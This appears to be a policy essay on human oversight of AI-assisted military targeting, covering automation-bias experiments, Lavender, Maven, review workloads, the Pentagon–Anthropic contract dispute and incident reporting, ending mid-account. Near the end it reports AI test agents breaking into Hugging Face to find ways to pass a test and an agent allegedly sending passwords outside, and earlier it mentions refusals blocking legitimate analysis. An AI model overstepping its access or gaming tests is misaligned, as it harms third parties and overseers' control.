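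In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time when a robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 participants, the reversal rate was 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's human appearance made little difference, as people reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements even when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box.

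These participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military identification. Unlike people in a good reviewing job, participants had only a fading memory to check the robot against, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't learn that the robot was useless.

### Results from soldiers and cadets

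Newer studies of people in uniform have found less deference. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

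Training may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the groups. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the adjusted estimates allow for this. Cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. A useful result for designers is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

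Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high because it counts anyone who did not switch answers. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" may come from cadets who already had the right answer.

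*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments that more closely resemble real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a working military targeting system and ran the experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias.

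This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer machines to people. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because people can approve fewer strikes without rejecting the wrong ones. Participants also knew they were being studied, and no commander was waiting for a list. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of moral advice. Sixty-two American cadets worked with a robot or human assistant for three months, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets moved towards that option, and 28 of those moved again when the assistant then recommended protecting civilians. The robot and the human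 were about equally persuasive. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the movement may come from being asked again.

Senior officers also say they want conditions on AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. But an officer who holds these views can still approve a doubtful target when tired.

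Taken together, the military studies contradict the claim that soldiers will simply obey the machine. But none of them tested how a reviewer behaves after weeks of handling a hundred targets a shift.

### Whether people and machines do better together

A reviewer is supposed to make the combined result better than the machine's alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this using 370 results from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Human–AI pairs scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below), measured in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. The researchers found that pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one, but that adding a human made the result worse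 when the AI was stronger.

The same researchers updated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), human-AI pairs beat humans working alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that second comparison, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, almost none of the papers were in the 2024 analysis, so the agreement between the two is fairly persuasive.

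The loss probably occurs because people can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they accept some bad ones and overrule some good ones. In the newer analysis, pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that this is only a correlation. The result still suggests giving the reviewer a different question from the machine's. For example, software might identify a vehicle as a rocket launcher, while a person finds out who lives next door and decides whether the expected harm is acceptable.

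### When human review adds little

If an AI is more accurate than any available person, people can improve their results by always following its advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that this raises the question of why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a human should take part at all.

In a hypothetical example, a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer catches five of the ten but also rejects 5% of the 990 correct targets, or about 50. The review takes time and reduces the number of correct decisions from 990 to about 945.

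Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. This reviewer prevents five wrongful attacks and loses about 50 legitimate targets, so the review is worthwhile if one wrongful attack is worse than ten missed targets. It clearly isn't worthwhile for incoming missiles, since one missed missile may sink the ship. It usually is worthwhile for people in a city, which is consistent with the rule in Additional Protocol I that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

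The case against review is therefore convincing when testers have measured the machine's error rate under current conditions, the reviewer sees only the same data as the machine, and the task is to recognise an object. Missile defence at sea, where sailors already supervise without approving each shot, can meet these conditions. The case is much weaker when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, or at the start of a war, when nobody yet knows how often the machine is wrong. It fails for judgements about proportionality, because no test set contains the right answer.

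Reviewers may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as ensuring that someone answers for the decision. PRIO (2025), a peace research institute in Oslo, reports the philosopher Jovana Davidovic's argument that rules must specify why a human should be involved, what kind of involvement is required and what the rules govern. A state that wants someone to be responsible should name the person who must decide and make sure that person has a real choice.

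### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and knew that about 10% were errors, but reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that it was a man.

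The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation and say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

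Outsiders can't determine how long the checks took without the system's logs. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 at ten minutes each. The 10% figure is the share of people on the list whom the system wrongly linked to militant groups, or about 3,700 people if the officers' figures are right. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people attacked by mistake.

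Under the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, the decision comes earlier but is no less important. A commander who lowers the required level of confidence adds names to the list, some of them wrong, before anyone reviews it. Somebody should record that choice and answer for it, just as an air-defence officer should answer for switching a battery to automatic.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

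The best-documented account of the 2026 campaign against Iran concerns the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Citing a Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command used it extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They say decision-support software played a key part in US attacks on thousands of targets in a short time.

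Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, wrote on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that AI could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

Both statements can be true whether or not the humans had much control. Software that saves six hours of searching through images improves human control if it gives a commander an extra hour to think, but may weaken it if the commander uses the saved time to approve more targets. To tell which happened, a supervisor would need to know how long officers spent on each proposal and how many they rejected. Cooper's assurance includes neither number.

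In earlier exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Many of those 2,000 presumably moved information around, which software can do better. But some of them could probably also tell when a report was out of date or a building had changed hands, and a team of 20 needs another way to find that out.

War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger as a "triage trap": software that sorts and filters information can narrow the options before the commander realises there was a choice. With ordinary automation bias, the commander still sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In a triage trap, a careful reviewer of the final list will not catch the problem, because the discarded options aren't on it.

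Even a perfectly accurate system could increase destruction. Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only so many. He says this argument rests on theory, and that nobody knows whether armies in such wars would destroy much less without the software. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that software-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets.

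### A shift of target reviews

This example uses invented rates to illustrate the effect of volume. A system proposes 100 targets in a shift, and ten are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target catches 30% of the errors, and one who spends ten minutes catches 80%.

| Proposed targets | Wrong targets | Time per target | Total review time | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
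| 100 | 10 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 minutes | 16.7 person-hours | 8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 seconds | 5.6 person-hours | 30 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 minutes | 167 person-hours | 80 | 20 |

With 100 targets, careful review prevents five more wrongful approvals than quick review and takes about 16 extra hours, or a little over three hours for each additional error caught. Few commanders would openly refuse to spend that time. With 1,000 targets, careful review would occupy 21 people for an eight-hour shift and would still let through 20 wrong targets, twice as many as the 100-target list contained before review.

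Quick review can become normal without anyone ordering reviewers to stop checking. If a commander sends 1,000 targets to four people who can each do six hours of real reviewing, they have 24 hours between them, or about 86 seconds per target. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander in a similar position, who must answer for AI recommendations that he can't fully audit "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". It notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard for this.

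### Limiting the volume and adding evidence

A state can prevent this by setting the review time first and calculating the number of targets from it. At ten minutes each, the team of four can review 144 targets in a shift. The software should stop accepting proposals at that number, because a busy team will exceed a limit that exists only in a manual. A commander who wants more targets must then provide more reviewers or choose which proposals matter most. Some legitimate targets will escape before the team reviews them, which is a real military disadvantage, and a force may need a separate, smaller queue for enemies firing at its troops.

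The reviewer also needs evidence that did not come through the system. If two people review the ten wrong targets in turn, each catches 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will let through 0.4 on average (10 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if both look at the same mislabelled image, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. A recent picture from another sensor, or a call to someone who knows the neighbourhood, is more useful than a second reviewer's approval.

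Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. These measures are easy to introduce, and similar ones reduced overtrust in a study on planning healthy meals. They are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because Holbrook's participants had recorded an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed theirs when the two differed.

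The screen should show the source and age of each piece of evidence, any reasons not to approve the target, and how often the system failed in tests under similar conditions. The West Point result suggests that trained users pay attention to test records. If time runs out before the operator decides, the system should treat the target as refused. A refusal must also take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes the same point about a diagnostic tool, which must apply the doctor's correction rather than override it.

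### Planting known errors

An army can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting proposals that it knows to be wrong. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. For targeting, it must be technically impossible to pass the planted proposals to a weapon, for example because they carry no usable coordinates. Some planted proposals should be correct, so that a reviewer can't get a good score by refusing everything.

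Suppose a reviewer sees three planted errors a shift and catches 24 of the 30 he sees over ten shifts. His measured rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. That range is too wide to rank individuals, but it's narrow enough to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches 30%.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Errors are similarly hard to catch when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. However, if planted errors are much more common than real ones, the measured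 catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

Reviewers should learn quickly which planted errors they missed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when participants also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse performance when they did not. The finding is tentative because the original experiments were not designed to test it. In war, the truth about a strike may take months to emerge, so planted cases may be a reviewer's only source of quick feedback.

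### Protecting people who refuse

A reviewer who finds an error must still be willing to report it. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that there is less careful deliberation when commanders measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. War on the Rocks likewise argues that doctrine, commanders' attitudes and how they evaluate people determine whether judgment is treated as a duty or an obstacle.

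Human control depends partly on how officers are evaluated. Better screens will not help much if officers are promoted for the number of targets they process. Evaluations should measure how well officers catch planted errors and exclude the number of targets they approve. An officer's refusal to approve a target should stand until someone outside the strike unit has examined it using separate evidence, and a commander who overrules it should sign for the decision. Like the office that approves weapons, reviewers should give a short reason for approvals as well as refusals.

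Counting refusals is as useful here as it is for legal reviews. In the invented example, even the hurried reviewer should refuse about 30 of every 1,000 targets. If a unit has approved 1,000 without refusing any, planting errors among later targets will show whether its reviewers have stopped checking.

Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures may call for personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The senior officers who wrote the procedures are then at fault, not the reviewer, and retraining the operators won't fix the mistake.

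### Training for failure

Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it takes people from ignorance to the level of knowledge at which they trust machines most. Their survey can't prove this, because it compared different people instead of following the same people through a course. But the risk is a good reason to spend training time on the particular system and its known failures instead of on AI in general.

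Operators should practise with a system that makes realistic errors, such as misidentifying a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, relying on a week-old image labelled as new, or giving a confident recommendation based on a single source. They should also practise under time pressure, because checking is slow and the habit is hard to keep when time is short. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed this kind of practice with false alarms before they went to Kuwait.

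Operators also need to keep the skill of working without the machine, because someone who can no longer do a task will struggle to tell when the machine is doing it badly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in about 22% afterwards when they worked without it. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop, and the result may not carry over to military tasks such as finding tanks.

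Regular shifts without the software would slow a unit down, but they would preserve its skill at handling targets by hand and show how many it can handle that way. Commanders should take part too. If the system fails during a campaign, they will have to decide whether to pause the strikes or continue at the slower rate, which will be easier to choose if they have worked at it before.

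## Setting terms for private AI suppliers

Units that practise without the software are also better prepared if the supplier changes or withdraws it. Armed forces used to order targeting computers built to their own specifications. They now increasingly buy general-purpose AI models, which companies train mostly for civilian customers and which not even the makers can fully inspect.

A private supplier's AI model comes with limits set by the company. Some are usage rules in the contract, such as a ban on using the model to aim weapons, and a user on a classified network could break one without the company finding out. Others are refusals that the company trained into the model, which take effect even when nobody at the company knows what the user asked. Refusals can also block legitimate work. An analyst who asks for a summary of an enemy's nerve-gas plan may get no answer because the request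 resembles one a terrorist might make.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes other ways a supplier can shape military decisions without commanding anyone or having bad intentions. An update can change what the model recommends, and the company's ability to withdraw gives it bargaining power. Officers may be unable to find out why the model left something out, and over time they may adapt their habits to whatever the main product does well.

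### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic says in a court petition that the Pentagon began using its model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September 2025 insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the petition.

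Anthropic argues that today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon replied that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains.

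The talks collapsed in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments normally use for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. On 4 March he sent the company formal notices under two statutes.

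The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems and still supporting the bombing campaign in Iran in late March.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the February orders and then published parts of it. The published text allows use for all lawful purposes and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company said it would keep its own safety filters running and supply the model only through the cloud, which makes the model harder to build into a weapon.

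Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. Reports in April described a contract allowing the government to use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly included wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX, but left out Anthropic, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

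OpenAI's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's, but the limit on weapons is much weaker. OpenAI's clause applies only where policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the clause may not exclude them. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was agreed, so later changes would not loosen it. This gives some protection if the directive is rewritten, as Trump ordered in June, but the existing directive already allows the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

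### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two notices in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found Anthropic had no backdoor into models deployed in national security systems. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply its technology, and officials kept discussing its newer Mythos model with the company.

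On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Anthropic's training of Claude, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals that it had since fixed.

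The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Lin examined the government's motive under one law and the appeals court examined the company's powers under another. Both allow the Pentagon to buy from someone else. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Lin's position is that the buyer may reject terms and the seller may refuse demands, but the state may not punish the refusal. After September, a refusal built into a model can still lead to a ban that covers the company's work with other defence contractors.

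That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and most send updates. Anthropic argues in its petition of 13 October that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The secretary must still find a national security risk, so the power has some limits. But a supplier deciding whether to ask for a restriction now has to consider that the request might count against it.

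On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation remained in force. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

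### Who should draw the limits

#### The elected government

Voters can't remove a company's board as they can a president. If suppliers could each forbid the missions they disliked, defence policy would depend partly on which firm had won the contract, and a soldier might discover a restriction only when the model refused to answer during an operation. A company that makes shells has no say in where the artillery fires them. Michael made a practical version of this argument on CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the firms in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons.

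His description of the terms is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that only two limits remained, unless he meant the terms for contractors rather than those offered to the department. The democratic argument is strong either way, but it is strongest when the armed forces have no substitute, because only then does a refusal to sell amount to a veto. By September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So Anthropic could delay the Pentagon for some months, but probably could not stop it from doing anything that another supplier would support.

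#### The company

The maker has seen how the model fails in thousands of situations that the buyer has never tested. A maker that knows its system misreads one scene in fifty has good reason not to sell it for firing without supervision, just as an aircraft maker sets a maximum speed. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Chinese scholar Jiang, reaches the same conclusion about language models in lethal weapons. Makers also have a legal reason in the United States to share what they know. The Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military contractor can escape liability for a design fault if it met reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

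This argument supports Anthropic's limit on weapons that fire without a human much better than its limit on state surveillance of citizens. The weapons limit rests on how reliably a model performs, so it should change when test results do. AI engineers have no special authority over surveillance, which is a question about rights. A company can still decline to take part, as any seller can. But its limits also depend on its finances and management, and several companies have withdrawn earlier pledges on weapons. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford that loss better than most companies, because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

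#### The legislature

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and would bind the next administration too. Legislators also debate in public, so people who would be under surveillance could find out what the rules allow. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to legislate through the defence authorisation act for 2027.

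The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that act would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an operation, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it would not write either of Anthropic's two limits into law in full. The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival bills by Democratic senators.

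Even this much may not pass. The House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's text, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still proposing additions late that month. Unless enacted, both bills will expire on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will control the committees that write the next ones.

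The three answers can be combined. The legislature should settle questions about rights, such as surveillance, and set the outer limits on weapons. Within those limits, the government decides how to use what it buys. The company should have to disclose what it knows about failures and should remain free not to sell. The testing office judges whether the system is reliable enough for the proposed use. The main drawback is that legislatures are slow, so for some years many of these limits will probably exist only in the contract.

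### What the contract needs to say

#### Permitted uses and refusals

A clause permitting "all lawful purposes" gives an operator very little guidance. A useful clause lists the permitted tasks, such as ranking vehicles in drone images for a person to check, and bars the model from starting an attack or changing the search area. It should incorporate the state's list of reserved decisions, so that a commander can't agree to something in procurement that the rules forbid in operations. Before delivery, the company should list the requests it knows the model will refuse, and testers should count an unexpected refusal as a failure, like a wrong answer. The contract also needs to name someone who can settle a dispute about a borderline request within hours.

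#### Changes to the model

The appeals court worried that Anthropic could send updates. A contract can remove most of that worry by requiring a fixed version that runs on servers the government controls, with every update blocked until the testing office approves it. The government should also keep the previous version so it can go back if the new one performs worse. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must already prevent material changes without their approval. But a fixed model keeps its known faults until someone finishes testing the repair.

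#### Access for testers

Testers need to run their own cases on the exact version that operators will use, with the company's filters on and off, because a filter may hide a fault or cause one. The White House budget office's rules for buying language models are a partial precedent. They describe resellers' disclosures of added controls such as "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. However, the rules exempt national security systems and are meant to keep models truthful and politically neutral.

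In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for buying "unbiased" AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that contractors must answer a written notice about an apparent violation within 15 business days, and that the guidance also covers subcontractors. The department could reuse much of this for safety requirements, but three weeks is far too long for a targeting fault, so contractors would have to answer those notices within a day.

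#### Logs and incident notices

The state should hold the logs, which should record the model's version, the request, the answer, any filter that was triggered and what the human did next. If the company holds them, investigators will need its cooperation to examine the company's product. The company still needs enough detail to fix faults, and engineers with security clearance can provide it without copying the whole log.

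American defence contracts already require contractors to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. A bipartisan bill, S. 5601, would require some AI companies to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the defence secretary would have to tell Congress within seven days. The bill would cover companies with at least $100 million in defence contracts that either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, notes that the bill also provides for voluntary guidance. The bill concentrates on espionage, theft and tampering, so a contract should separately require notice when a company finds that its model makes dangerous mistakes.

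Such a duty would be better worded if it named AI agents and said who must report when a contractor brings in another company's software. In October 2026 WIRED published allegations that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon network for about two months, and that the agent had apparently sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* points out that nobody has publicly established whether the 72-hour rule applied.

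#### Replacement and the off switch

The contract should let the state export its data, instructions and test cases in a form that another model can use. It should also require the company to keep the old version running for a handover period, perhaps six months, even if the two sides are in dispute.

A company should not be able to switch off a model during an operation. But it may be the first to learn that the model is dangerous, so it needs a right to request an urgent suspension. The request should go to the body with the power to stop systems already in use. That body should answer within a fixed number of hours and record its reasons. The commander can stop using the model at any time.

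### Owning the boundary of decision

Wei and Shu want the state to build most of these protections into its own software. They define "decision sovereignty" as state control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models and reviewers, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who approves the final action. Commercial models would be replaceable parts within that structure.

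In one proposed design, a request to find rocket launchers in a valley would first go to the state's software, which labels the source of each image. A commercial model then returns a list of possible launchers in a standard format. The state's software checks the list against the permitted area and the required confidence, sends doubtful cases to a more senior reviewer and records each step. The model can't send anything to a weapon, so no action follows until an authorised person approves it. If the supplier withdraws, another model does the same job, or the unit continues with fewer functions.

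This seems right for versions, logs and final approval, and it would make many arguments with suppliers less urgent. But it is expensive, because the state needs its own engineers and has to test the spare model as thoroughly as the main one. For the howitzer drone, that would mean 11,960 trials instead of 5,980, with more after each update. A standard format may also discard whatever one model does better than the others.

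The design doesn't prevent a triage trap, because the state's software can't check a launcher or a school that the model left off the list. State control over refusals also removes the company's limits and leaves the armed forces to restrain themselves. This is safe only if an outside body supervises them. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and they have published only an outline of a proprietary method, so outsiders can't yet test whether it works.

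### Signs that the terms are failing

An auditor can assess how much an armed force depends on an AI supplier by asking how long it would take to replace the force's main model and when the force last tried. The Pentagon planned to take roughly seven months, from the orders in late February to completion in October, and for part of that time it fought a war using a product it had labelled a security risk. Agreements with eight companies reduce this dependence only if at least two of their models can do the same job and run on infrastructure that wouldn't fail at the same time.

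Secret terms are harder to judge. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as ad hoc. OpenAI has published only parts of its agreement. Technical safeguards may need to stay secret so that enemies can't defeat them, but the list of forbidden uses rarely needs to. Unless a legislative committee with security clearance can read the whole contract, nobody outside the deal can tell whether its limits have any effect.

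Contract limits that depend on "lawful use" don't prevent uses that no law forbids. In January 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone-location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. Its staff had searched the data on Americans' phones only five times in two and a half years. An AI model could search the same data for everyone, every day, and on the agency's reading of the law that would not need a warrant either. An auditor should therefore check which law each limit in a contract depends on, and whether the contract would still forbid the use if that law turned out not to cover it.

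## Reporting, stopping and investigating failures

A contract can oblige a supplier to keep logs and report faults, but somebody has to read the logs and act on the reports. Suppose one of the howitzer drones destroys a combine harvester and kills the driver. The army has to find out quickly whether one sensor failed or every copy of the software has the fault, because other units are flying drones that run it.

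| Step | Who should do it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The unit, in logs that the state holds | The log shows what the machine did but not what the operator saw |
| Detect | The duty officer, and a monitoring team outside the unit | Nobody reads the logs, or staff take a warning for a technical glitch |
| Stop | The commander for one system, the supervising body for every copy | Staff wait for proof |
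| Notify | The office that runs the system | Staff wait until they know all the facts |
| Preserve evidence | An officer from outside the unit | Engineers repair the system and erase the evidence |
| Investigate | An office that did not buy, approve or use the system | The organisation under investigation chooses the questions |
| Correct | The supplier, then the testing office | They retrain the operator and leave the software alone |
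| Publish | The investigating office | Officials classify what is embarrassing along with what is secret |

The threshold for reporting should be low. If units report only deaths, the army learns nothing from a drone that locked on to a harvester and then lost track of it behind a barn. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents only when they may involve violations of IHL. This would leave out most near misses and probably most friendly fire.

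Armed forces publish very little about failures of this kind. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from AI companies whose agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Armed forces buy models from some of these companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own alert to 19 July and its discovery of the connection to 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced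 its involvement on 21 July.

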